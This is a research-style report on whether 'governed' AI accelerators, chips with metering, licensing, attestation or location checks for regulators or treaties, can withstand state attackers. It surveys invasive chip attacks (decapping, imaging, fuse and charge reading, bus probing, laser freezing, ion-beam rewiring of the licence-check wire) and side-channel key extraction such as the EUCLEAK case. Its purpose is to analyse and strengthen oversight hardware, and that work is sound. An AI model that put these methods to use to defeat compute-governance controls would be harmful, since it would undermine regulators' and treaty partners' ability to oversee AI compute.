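# Tamper resistance of governed AI chips against state attackers

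## What does a governed AI chip have to protect, and from whom?

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a specialised processor for training and running large AI models) with a function that reports on or limits its use for the benefit of someone other than its owner. That someone might be a domestic regulator, a government that licenses exports, or the other party to a treaty. Manufacturers already sell many of the security features such a function would need, but as of 2026 most of the functions are still proposals.

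Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects that can't be copied like files, and because few firms make the advanced ones. Existing rules are less dependable. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Analysts cited in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately downgraded chips reached China through grey markets despite export controls. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms, possibly including periodic location checks,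 before export.

Any such mechanism sits in a building owned by the party it constrains, which may be a state with its own semiconductor industry. Whether it can withstand that owner's attacks depends on its tamper resistance.

### What the functions do

The proposals share a few functions. A chip can prove its location by signing a random challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, and using several servers narrows down its location. A meter measures arithmetic operations, clock cycles, memory transfers or energy use. A licence is a signed file that permits a set amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock in roughly this way. The most ambitious function is workload attestation, in which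 the chip signs a report on what it ran, for example that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these in one design, called flexHEG. A separate, auditable "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks the chip's work against agreed rules. An enclosure surrounds both and wipes their keys if someone breaks in. None of this is close to being a commercial product. Ansari sorted twenty governance mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among those that still need research and development.

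### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

All four functions depend on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks everything else. Nothing checks the root itself, so manufacturers fix it in the silicon.

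The first function of the root of trust is secure boot. When the chip powers up, it checks whether its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) has a valid signature from an authorised party, and runs the firmware only if it does. But an old version can have a valid signature and a known vulnerability. Rollback protection blocks such versions by storing a version number and rejecting any firmware numbered below it (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

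Attestation is a signed report from a chip stating what it is and what firmware or software it runs. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the process on the H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private identity key into tiny fuses on each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key for signing reports and certifies it with the first. A party that wants a report sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs and returns that number with measurements of its hardware and software. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, confirms that the random number is the one just sent (which rules out a recording of an earlier report), and compares the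 measurements with reference values. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips also rely on a fused key and signed firmware.

Each of those steps checks a signature or a number, so an attacker who has copied the identity key can forge a report that passes all of them. The verifier's only remaining defense is revocation, which requires knowing that the key was stolen.

### What an attacker would go for

A licence scheme shows most of what a governed chip has to protect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the provider signs and numbers each licence and ties it to a single chip's identity number. The signature prevents forgery, the numbering stops an owner from using a licence twice, and the identity number stops one licence from serving many chips. Each protection depends on something stored or measured on the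 chip. Petrie and Aarne also require a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers.

| Asset | What the attacker does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Copies it | Another machine can sign reports in this chip's name |
| Stored public key for licences or firmware | Replaces it | The chip accepts licences or firmware that the owner has signed |
| Device identity number | Changes it | One licence unlocks many chips |
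| Firmware version number and licence counter | Sets them back | Flawed old firmware and spent licences work again |
| Usage meter | Resets it or cuts its inputs | The chip does more work than it reports |
| Clock | Stops or slows it | A licence with an end date never expires |
| Random number source | Makes it predictable | An old message can pass as a fresh one |
| Wires that carry the decision | Cuts or forces them | The chip runs at full speed whatever the result of the check |

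Only the device key has to stay secret. The provider can publish its public key, but nobody must be able to overwrite the copy in the chip. The counters, the clock and the meter also have to be protected from tampering, and hiding their values would not do that.

The wires deserve more attention than they usually get, because an attacker who controls them doesn't need to attack anything else in the table. Even if a signature check is flawless, a circuit still has to carry its yes-or-no result to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute (2025)* raises a related concern that off-switches implemented in firmware on existing security hardware have single points of failure that physical attackers can target.

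### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly served the person using the chip, by keeping thieves, malicious software and other customers away from that person's data. O'Gara and colleagues point out that governance reverses this, since the users could be the attackers. There is some precedent in phones that block unauthorised applications and security modules that stop players from cheating in video games, which Aarne, Fist and Withers mention in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). But the owners of those devices seldom had a laboratory, and they had little to gain from defeating the protections.

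An owner has advantages that a thief lacks. The owner can work without interruption, controls the power supply, cooling and network connection, and can buy spare chips of the same model and ruin them while learning how to open the next. The owner's time is still somewhat limited. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that a new generation with the old flaws repaired makes attackers start again. Both points assume that the owner can get the new generation. A state under export controls may keep using its old chips for longer, and repairs in a future design don't protect chips already installed.

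The first advantage of a state with a chip industry is its instruments. Manufacturers need failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips fail, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the same methods let an attacker inspect and modify a chip's operation. The tools include scanning electron microscopes, which image circuits, and focused ion beams, which cut and deposit material at nanometre scale. Both are getting cheaper. Smaller features and more layers of metal make a security circuit harder for an attacker to find and reach, but they also make a hidden malicious circuit harder for a defender to spot.

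Packaging plants have the skill to take chips apart and reassemble them in quantity. Press reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those lines did not defeat any security function, so they are little evidence of how hard that would be, but they show that factories can rework AI hardware.

A state may also tamper with the design before the chip is made. Petrie and Aarne consider a treaty in which the states under verification help to design and make the hardware. They think deliberate weaknesses planted then, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one specific kind of laser attack, could be very hard to protect against with confidence. A state could also attack without access to the chip, by stealing the keys that authorise licences or updates, or by finding a workload that complies with the letter of the rules but defeats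 their purpose.

### Degrees of hostility and degrees of protection

Aarne, Fist and Withers classify adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still need to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered. Because the settings describe conduct, a state can move from the second to the third within hours by withdrawing from a treaty.

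O'Gara and colleagues use four matching terms for the defences. Tamper-proof measures make tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given that attacker's skills and budget. Tamper-resistant measures make it too costly for some relevant attackers but not for all. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that tampering has happened, but do not prevent it. Tamper-responsive measures, which O'Gara and colleagues call "tamper-respondent", react to detected tampering, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

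The first definition is stricter than ordinary usage because it includes a list of attackers. Anyone who calls an enclosure tamper-proof must say who is on the list, and a device that withstands every company may be only tamper-resistant once the list includes a state. Petrie and colleagues call the flexHEG enclosure tamper-proof, but this is better read as a goal, because they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Tamper evidence requires that someone be allowed to inspect the device.

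### One key, some chips, or the whole fleet

Petrie and Aarne's threat models for the flexHEG design range from companies under domestic regulation to states that openly break a treaty. These attackers have three different goals, and a defence that is adequate against one may fail against another. If an attacker spends F on working out a method and then c on each of n chips, the total cost is F + c × n.

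An attacker who wants one secret needs to succeed on only one chip. The method can be slow, can destroy several samples, and need not leave a working chip behind. Petrie and Aarne note that breaking a single device may be enough to steal sensitive data. A stolen device key gives the attacker at least one false identity. In a location verification scheme, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip's owner could load the key onto a chip somewhere else and have it answer the servers in place of the original. How much more the attacker can do with one key depends on whether the verifier would notice an improbable amount of work reported under one identity.

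An owner who secretly tampers with some of its chips has to keep them working and make them look untouched whenever an inspector might examine them, unless it can plausibly report them lost. Secrecy also limits how many people can be involved. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to tell only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, though they note that dozens of people at Volkswagen helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. They imagine a state using hundreds of specialists in a covert effort, because states routinely keep such secrets.

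A state that decides to openly remove the controls from its whole fleet of chips doesn't need to hide the work, and might assign thousands of experts to it. But it may have thousands or millions of chips to modify. A process that destroys one chip in three is tolerable for stealing a key, but very expensive when the state wants working chips afterwards. Whether the attack is practical depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment and the time per chip, which this report covers later when it considers the cost of defeating a fleet.

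The exception is a class break, which is an attack that, once found, works on every device of a type at almost no further cost. In the formula, c falls to nearly zero, and the size of the fleet no longer provides protection. A flaw in the firmware's logic can have this effect because every chip runs the same firmware, and so can a secret shared across chips. Petrie and Aarne discuss a design in which tampering destroys a chip's own key, leaving it unable to decrypt firmware it needs to run. They note that a sophisticated attacker would have to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from one disloyal employee at the manufacturer, to revive every chip. This is why they require security against attacks that leave the hardware intact, which scale across chips, but only resistance to attacks that cut into it.

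### Proving past use and limiting future use

A treaty partner may want to know how the chips were used in the past, or may want assurance that they cannot be used in certain ways in the future. Petrie and Aarne argue that these two goals require different protection. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a record of past use, provided that nobody could open a large number of devices without detection. If the owner openly breaks the seals, the other side still gets the warning that verification is meant to provide.

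A limit on future use has to hold even after a state renounces the agreement. If the state then starts opening servers, evidence of tampering gives other countries no new information, and the state can still use the chips. The enclosure must therefore detect the entry and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the keys or the circuits that enforce the limit. Whether any enclosure can react in time is a separate engineering question.

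Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard for governance hardware in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear material without claiming to make diversion impossible. The analogy holds for metering and reporting, but not for a licence meant to bind a state that no longer cares whether it is caught.

### What manufacturers undertake to protect

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined the H100 as a basis for governance. According to Ansari's summary, they found that the chip already had much of what governance would need: fused keys, secure boot, attestation, and counters for operations, memory traffic and power. The weakness was that the counters were designed for debugging, can be reached through firmware interfaces, and were never meant to resist an owner trying to falsify them. CNAS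 likewise concluded that month that vendors do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Nvidia's H100 paper of July 2023 includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats it covers, meaning devices placed on the connections between components to read data. It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats both statements unchanged for the next generation.

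Since 2023, protection has improved mostly by covering more hardware. By August 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing, which shields a customer's code and data from the operator of the server, covered groups of up to eight chips, and on Blackwell it also encrypted the links between them. Ansari's remark in April 2026 that such systems do not yet support several GPUs was therefore already out of date. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's 2026 product page, describes the feature as covering a full rack of its Rubin generation. Encrypting more links helps against an attacker who taps a wire but does not stop one who opens the chip.

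Confidential computing treats the server's operator as a possible enemy, so it is closer to what governance needs than most chip security, but it still differs in three ways. The operator's software can switch the confidential mode off and keep using the chip. Denial of service is out of scope, so the operator may cut the power or the network. And in full confidential mode, Nvidia disables the performance counters that the cheapest metering proposals would reuse, because they could leak information about a customer's work. Outsiders also have trouble checking the system. The 2026 study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which is a problem for a device that rival states would both have to trust.

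The evidence on AMD is thinner. A press report from late 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes a security veteran who was surprised that Intel and AMD declare physical access entirely out of scope. This also matters for Nvidia, because confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips depends on an Intel or AMD processor with its own protections. In January 2026, VentureBeat compared AMD's and Nvidia's newest racks and reported that AMD prioritises open standards, while Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component. CNAS reported in 2024 that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Because Google both owns and verifies those chips, its practice doesn't show how well a chip would resist tampering in hostile hands.

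## Can a state laboratory read or rewire a chip from the inside?

The "sophisticated physical attacks" that Nvidia puts out of scope usually start with opening the chip's package. Security engineers call such attacks invasive. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a set of workshop slides, describes them as expensive but almost unlimited in what they can extract, and says they leave evidence or even destroy the device.

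Researchers have been reading and rewiring smartcards and similar security chips since the 1990s. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) warned that designers should not expect to keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent. A senior government agency official who read their draft agreed, and said that the most a designer can do is make an attack slower and more expensive. Published invasive attacks on AI accelerators are hard to find, so the evidence that a state could do the same to a governed AI chip comes from attacks on older and mostly much smaller chips.

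The package contains the die, a thin slab of silicon. Its transistors sit on one face, under layers of metal wiring that connect them. Engineers call the wired side the front and the bare silicon side the back.

### Opening the package and thinning the silicon

Manufacturers seal most small chips in epoxy resin, which acid dissolves without harming the silicon. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a smartcard processor with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, and it still worked afterwards. Exposing the silicon in an AI accelerator takes even less chemistry, because manufacturers mount the die face down, an arrangement called flip-chip, with its back toward the heat sink. Removing the heat sink and any lid exposes the back of the die.

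Several of the methods below work through the back of the chip and require close access to the transistors, so the laboratory first polishes and etches away most of the silicon. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, says that only 2 to 5 micrometres should remain for features smaller than 65 nanometres. A mistake ruins the chip, which is one reason an owner benefits from having plenty of spares.

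### Imaging the circuit

The laboratory needs a map of the circuit to locate anything on the chip. An electron microscope can resolve a few nanometres but images only the surface, so technicians destroy the chip by stripping it one layer at a time, photograph each layer and use software to reconstruct the circuit. Anderson and Kuhn reported that a Cambridge team had reconstructed Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and that such work usually required about six copies of a chip. By 2020, according to Anderson's chapter, companies in China were selling the service for 30 cents per logic gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard.

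At that price, mapping a whole AI accelerator would cost billions of dollars, since Ansari puts the H100 at 80 billion transistors and a simple gate uses about four. But an attacker targeting a licence check doesn't need the whole map. Most of an accelerator consists of the same arithmetic and memory circuits repeated many times, and mapping a security block of a million gates would cost $300,000. The real price would probably be higher, because the quoted rate is for chips with much larger features and the attacker has to find the block first.

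X-rays may make this easier. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam steps across a sample in overlapping spots, and a computer combines the scattering patterns into a three-dimensional image. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes an early test on part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor. The best resolution was 15 nanometres in 2017, and a Swiss-led team reached 4 nanometres in 2024. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports that this was enough to study a commercial chip down to individual transistors.

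To get that result, the researchers used a focused ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. A related technique, laminography, works on flat samples without cutting, but the institute's published resolution for it is 18.9 nanometres, on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* credits the non-destructive method with 4 nanometres, but it seems to merge the two results. Both techniques need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, which a state could use but most criminals could not.

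An image of a chip normally shows the circuit's layout but not the data it holds. Fuses are an exception, because burning one changes its physical structure. Anderson's chapter says that a laboratory can strip a chip down, apply a chemical stain and read a fused key. It describes the attack as being of limited interest where every device has a different key, since the attack destroys the device. That is true for someone trying to get into one particular phone, but the owner of ten thousand governed chips can easily sacrifice one to get its key. The H100 keeps its identity key in fuses. Whether anyone could read them this way would depend on the type of fuse and on whether the stored value is encrypted.

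### Reading stored charge

Flash and EEPROM memory keep data without power by trapping a few hundred electrons in each cell. If the laboratory removes the silicon behind the cells, an electron microscope can show which hold charge. Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods worked out how to automate this in 2016. By 2020, a laboratory could read the whole memory of a typical security chip with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits, according to Anderson's chapter.

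Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, have since used the method to recover data from a 16-kilobyte memory chip in the airbag controller of a wrecked Mercedes van. An electrical surge had blown a hole in the chip's package and evaporated some of the silicon, and molten gold had filled the cavity. They first practised on blank chips of the same model, filling two with known data to learn which cell held which bit. They then recovered everything on the damaged chip, and its error-correction codes showed no errors. They value the necessary laboratory at more than several hundred thousand euros.

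This matters for tamper response because wrecking a chip does not necessarily erase its data. Anderson and Kuhn describe a similar problem with a control device for nuclear weapons designed to blow itself up. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart.

The airbag memory had 130-nanometre features, and Skorobogatov and Vertal expect the technique to be harder to use on smaller ones. It also doesn't apply directly to a key stored in fuses, though it would apply to any secret a designer put in a separate flash chip beside the accelerator.

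### Probing the wires

A chip may store everything in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt its instructions to run them. Attackers therefore target the bus, the wires that carry data to the processor. They use a probing station, a microscope with fine needles on precise mechanical arms. Manufacturers use these stations for testing and sell them second-hand. Unless the chip disguises its computations, a recording from a single bus wire can be enough to work out a key.

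The best-documented case is Christopher Tarnovsky's 2010 attack on an Infineon security chip. Many PCs used chips from the same family as their Trusted Platform Module, which stores keys and supports secure boot. According to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each, stripped and photographed them layer by layer, and used the images to plan a route into an intact one. A fine wire mesh covered the chip and would disable it if cut. Tarnovsky bridged the mesh's circuits, made holes 3 micrometres wide between them, and read unencrypted data from the bus.

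GCN reports that the work took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports about nine. Tarnovsky estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. After that, each further chip took six or seven hours. In the formula F + c × n, F was modest and c was most of a working day for a skilled person. CBS News reported that Tarnovsky believed the technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design.

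The 2001 edition of Anderson's textbook said that no known technology could protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. According to later editions, defences had improved by 2007, and an attacker could face a year's delay and costs of over a million dollars with no certainty of success. By 2020 attackers were catching up, and the textbook predicted that the cost of cloning a smartcard would fall to tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps lower. One reason was that most security chips had stayed at around 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were building tools for 9 nanometres.

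### Reading signals through the back

Probing needles become less useful as wires shrink and more layers of metal cover them. By 2007 smartcards typically had seven metal layers, which also blocked laser probing from the front. But silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so attackers began probing through the back of the chip.

In laser probing, the laboratory focuses an infrared beam on a transistor and measures the reflection, which varies with the voltage there. Holding the beam at one point records the signal over time, and scanning it across an area shows which transistors are switching at a chosen frequency. A variant called laser logic state imaging can read data that is not changing. The operator makes the supply voltage ripple slightly, and the ripple shows up in transistors that are switched on but not in those that are off. These methods use commercial microscopes that chipmakers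 buy for failure analysis. Transistors also glow faintly as they switch. In 2009 Skorobogatov used a light detector sold to amateur astronomers to read an encryption key from a 130-nanometre chip whose defences Anderson had advised on. He first raised the supply voltage to brighten the glow.

The chip was an FPGA, a type whose circuitry the customer configures after purchase, usually by loading an encrypted file. FPGAs became the standard target for optical work. In 2021, Jean-Pierre Seifert's group in Berlin published an influential study of logic state imaging, which can capture many registers (the small memories that hold data in use) in one snapshot. This defeats masking, a common defence that mixes secrets with fresh random numbers so that an attacker can't recover them by averaging many measurements.

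To take a snapshot, the attacker has to keep the data from changing by stopping the clock that drives the circuit, and well-protected chips detect this. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) avoided detection by dropping the supply voltage so fast that the transistors stopped switching before the alarm circuits could act, but not so far that the registers lost their contents. With the chip in this state, they read out secret bits by laser on one 28-nanometre FPGA and by radio-frequency measurements on another. They chose a flip-chip device for the laser attack because it gave access to the back of the chip. The attacker also needs control of the power supply and a second device to practise on, both of which the owner of a governed chip would have.

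In 2026 some of the same researchers stopped clocks by cooling chips with liquid nitrogen instead. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results on three FPGA products. On one, the temperature and voltage readings stopped updating. On another, the clock stopped without triggering the signal meant to report its failure.

The size of the laser spot physically limits optical methods. According to Anderson's chapter, the spot is about a micrometre wide even with special lenses. The Paul Scherrer Institute puts advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so one spot covers roughly 80 transistors. This makes reading a single bit much harder than on a 28-nanometre FPGA. It may still be possible, since an attacker can repeat the measurement on a frozen chip and compare it with a spare chip holding known data, but none of the experiments above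 shows that this works.

### Rewiring with an ion beam

A focused ion beam can change a chip, whereas the methods described so far only read one. The beam mills away material with a resolution below 10 nanometres and, with a suitable gas, deposits metal or insulator to within a few tens of nanometres. In 1996 such machines cost several million dollars. By 2020 many university laboratories had one, and anyone could rent time on one for about $100 an hour.

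Attackers can use a focused ion beam to drill down to a buried wire, line the hole with insulator, fill it with metal and build a contact pad on top for a needle. They can also reconnect a fuse that the manufacturer blew to disable a factory test mode. Anderson and Kuhn describe pay-television pirates who disconnected most of a smartcard's processor from the bus, leaving only the part that steps through memory addresses, so they could read the card's secrets with one needle.

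The obvious edit to a governed chip is to cut the wire that carries the licence check's result, or to fix that wire permanently at "yes". Unlike a stolen key, this edit unlocks only the chip it is made on, and only if the chip still works afterwards.

Flip-chip mounting makes it harder to edit a chip with an ion beam. On a smartcard, the beam first reaches the chip's uppermost wires, which are its coarsest. On a flip-chip die, those wires face down into the package, so a beam coming from the back first reaches the transistors and the finest wires, where a cut a few tens of nanometres off target would hit something else. The alternative is to detach the die, edit its front and mount it again. Chipmakers already have the skill to repair prototypes with ion beams, but a repaired prototype only has to run long enough for tests, while an accelerator has to draw hundreds of watts for years.

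### Defences on the die

The mesh that Tarnovsky bridged is the oldest serious defence. STMicroelectronics introduced it in 1995 as a single sensor line zigzagging over the top of the chip. If the line was broken or shorted at power-up, the chip overwrote its keys. Attackers responded by holding the line at the expected voltage with a needle. Manufacturers then used several lines carrying real signals, and attackers used ion beams to repair the lines they cut. Hard coatings such as silicon carbide slow an ion beam. A mesh makes an attack harder, but it covers only the front of the chip, and most newer methods go in through the back.

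Light sensors have a mixed record. Anderson and Kuhn found in 1996 that designers often left them unused for fear of false alarms, and that attackers could fairly easily find and avoid the ones in use. The chip Tarnovsky attacked also had light sensors. Newer detectors for FPGAs sense a laser by how its heat changes the speed of nearby circuits.

Any such sensor has to detect the attack and then finish erasing the secrets, and either step can fail. Mitard and colleagues were able to prevent the erasure because the erasing circuit needed a clock that had stopped. In later tests, an erasing circuit that works without a clock withstood the sudden voltage drop, but cooling the chip disrupted the circuit's timing. Heating the detector locally helped, but required more power and circuitry.

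Sensors also drift as they age. Cetin and colleagues ran an FPGA hot and above its normal voltage for 535 hours to imitate ageing. The output of one type of delay sensor fell by 44 percent, mostly in the first 100 hours. The chip's built-in temperature sensor returned only invalid readings from hour 36, and no alarm went off. The experiment used accelerated ageing on one inexpensive part and did not test whether attacks became easier. But an accelerator runs hot for years, so a threshold set at the factory may be wrong by the time anyone attacks. Tightening the threshold to catch more attacks will occasionally wipe a working chip, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

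Another approach is to keep the key out of reach most of the time. Pay-television companies gave each card several keys and let only the current one appear on the bus. Oliver Kömmerling defeated this by disabling part of the instruction decoder, so that the processor read through its whole memory and put every key on the bus. A physical unclonable function (PUF) goes further by generating the key from random manufacturing variations at power-up instead of storing it. That should stop anyone from reading the key out of an unpowered chip, and it would also protect a key stored in fuses if the fuses held only an encrypted copy.

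But some circuit has to read the PUF and put the key in a register to use it. The key normally exists for microseconds, but an attacker who freezes the chip at that moment can study the key for as long as the chip stays frozen. Mitard and colleagues' method seems well suited to this, though they did not attack a PUF. Seifert's group had earlier attacked more elaborate PUFs by modelling their behaviour with machine learning and by using lasers to disable parts of them.

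### What changes with an AI accelerator

Smartcards were easy targets partly because they were old technology. A laboratory equipped for current processors had far more precision than it needed for a card with 100-nanometre features. An AI accelerator is a current processor, so the same laboratory would have no precision to spare.

The tools a chip factory uses for failure analysis can also be used to attack chips, so a state's ability to attack a chip probably depends on how advanced its own factories are. A country that makes chips with features of a few nanometres must be able to look inside them to fix production faults. A country one or two generations behind may also have less advanced tools, though it can try to buy better ones.

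Complexity, which O'Gara and colleagues expect to hinder both attackers and inspectors, protects a chip model only temporarily. Hiding a circuit among billions of transistors delays the first attack, but once someone has found it, they know where it is on every chip of that model. In 2000, Sony hid the authentication logic of its PlayStation 2 in a large graphics chip, and companies selling rival memory cards overcame this protection after several years and millions of dollars.

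Packaging adds more weak points. An accelerator usually combines compute dies and stacks of memory on an interposer, a base layer that wires them together. The connections between dies are larger and easier to reach than those within a die. Pay-television companies once put the decryption circuit on a separate chip inside the card. This chip always computed the key, and the main processor controlled whether to release it, so pirates tapped the wire between the two. A governance design that puts the check on one die and the computing on another would have to encrypt and authenticate the data sent between them.

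Chipmakers are starting to move power wiring to the back of the die. This could help defenders because the metal would obstruct infrared light, much as the front layers did by 2007, but it would not stop X-rays. Chipmakers will also need some way to debug these chips, and whatever they devise will be available to attackers too.

The published evidence is therefore stronger for stealing a key than for rewiring a chip. A key thief can ruin dozens of chips, needs to succeed only once, and can choose whichever method the designer guarded against least. Rewiring requires fine work on a chip that must then run at full power, and no public result comes close to that on an accelerator. It is safer for a designer to assume that a determined state will eventually extract the key of some chip. For that situation, Anderson and Kuhn advised building the system so that losing a moderate number of devices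 is not disastrous. Here that means giving every chip its own key, storing no shared secret on any of them, and having verifiers look for one identity that reports from two places or reports more work than one chip could do.

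## Can secret keys be measured without opening the chip?

An attacker may not need to open the package to extract a chip's secret keys. The chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, including its keys, and an attacker can measure both from outside. Engineers call such a leak a side channel. The measurements don't damage the chip, so an owner could extract the key and still present an intact chip to an inspector.

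### From power readings to a key

A circuit draws a small pulse of current whenever a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. Bits that stay the same leak little information, as Saarinen (2025) explains in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*. When a register full of zeros changes to a value with eight ones, the chip draws slightly more current than when it changes to a value with four. The changing current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

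Correlation power analysis uses these differences to find a key. *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2025) divides it into four steps. First, the attacker records the chip's power use while it processes many known inputs with the same key. Second, the attacker takes a small part of the key, such as one byte, and works out what the chip would have computed from each input for each of the 256 possible values. Third, the attacker predicts how many bits would have changed in each case. Fourth, the attacker compares the predictions with the recordings, and the guess that correlates best is probably right. The attacker can reuse the recordings for every other byte, so a 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

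The number of recordings an attacker needs depends on the correlation ρ between the measurements and the prediction from the correct key guess, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. With N recordings, a wrong guess shows a chance correlation of around 1/√N. For the right guess to stand out by a factor of five, ρ must exceed 5/√N, so N must exceed 25/ρ². That is 2,500 recordings at ρ = 0.1 and 250,000 at ρ = 0.01.

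### A small circuit in a noisy chip

An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and its root of trust uses a tiny fraction of that. When noise dominates, ρ is roughly the key-dependent signal divided by the noise. If the signal is one milliwatt and the rest of the chip fluctuates at random by one watt, ρ is about 0.001 and the attack needs 25 million recordings.

But the owner controls much of that noise. The owner can leave the arithmetic circuits idle while the root of trust signs, and secure boot runs before any workload starts. If the root of trust has its own power supply, the attacker can measure there instead of at the main supply. A small coil over the right spot also picks up nearby currents more strongly than distant ones.

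Researchers have extracted keys from encryption running as an ordinary program on a graphics processor (GPU), despite noise in the measurements. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes an early power attack in which Luo and colleagues extracted the last-round key of AES, a standard cipher, even though the GPU ran its threads in an unpredictable order and encrypted many blocks at once. Later attacks used timing. According to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026), the original timing method no longer recovers the key on today's memory caches, but a newer attack called Trident uses a second timing difference as well and recovers the full key.

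Other researchers have targeted the AI models. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes one attack that worked out the architectures of 64 neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and another that picked up signals from six metres away through a wall. Recovering a model's weights is harder. Lee, Ashok and colleagues report in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) that an attempt to do this on a commercial accelerator for small devices did not fully succeed, even with very basic networks. They give several reasons: many arithmetic units work at once, the weights are far larger than a key, and the attacker may not know the model's design.

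None of these experiments recovered an accelerator's device key. But the obstacles that Lee and colleagues list do little to protect such a key, because the key is short and a small circuit processes it with a published algorithm.

### Keys taken from certified chips

The best evidence on device keys comes from security chips. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche) showed how to extract signing keys from chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The chips used ECDSA, a common signature scheme in which each signature needs a fresh secret number. Anyone who learns that number for one signature can calculate the permanent key.

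Infineon's code computed the inverse of the secret number, and how long each step took depended on the number's value. The code first multiplied the number by a random 32-bit value to disguise it, but 32 bits were too few to stop Roche from recovering the original. He demonstrated the complete attack on a smartcard and on a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to websites.

Roche had to open the YubiKey's plastic case but not the chip's package. His equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for an oscilloscope that he used on the YubiKey but thought unnecessary. He needed about 40 signatures per key, which took a few minutes to record. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it manual work that he expected to automate. Tarnovsky's invasive attack had taken hours of skilled work on each chip. The research behind Roche's attack took two years.

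The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest or second-highest level of vulnerability testing. So a certificate is weak evidence that a chip would withstand a state. Infineon has since written a patch that uses a much longer random value, but most chips already in use cannot receive it and will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

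Repeating the measurement took much less time than finding the flaw. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group captured the same signals within two weeks using a home-made probe, but ran out of time before extracting a key.

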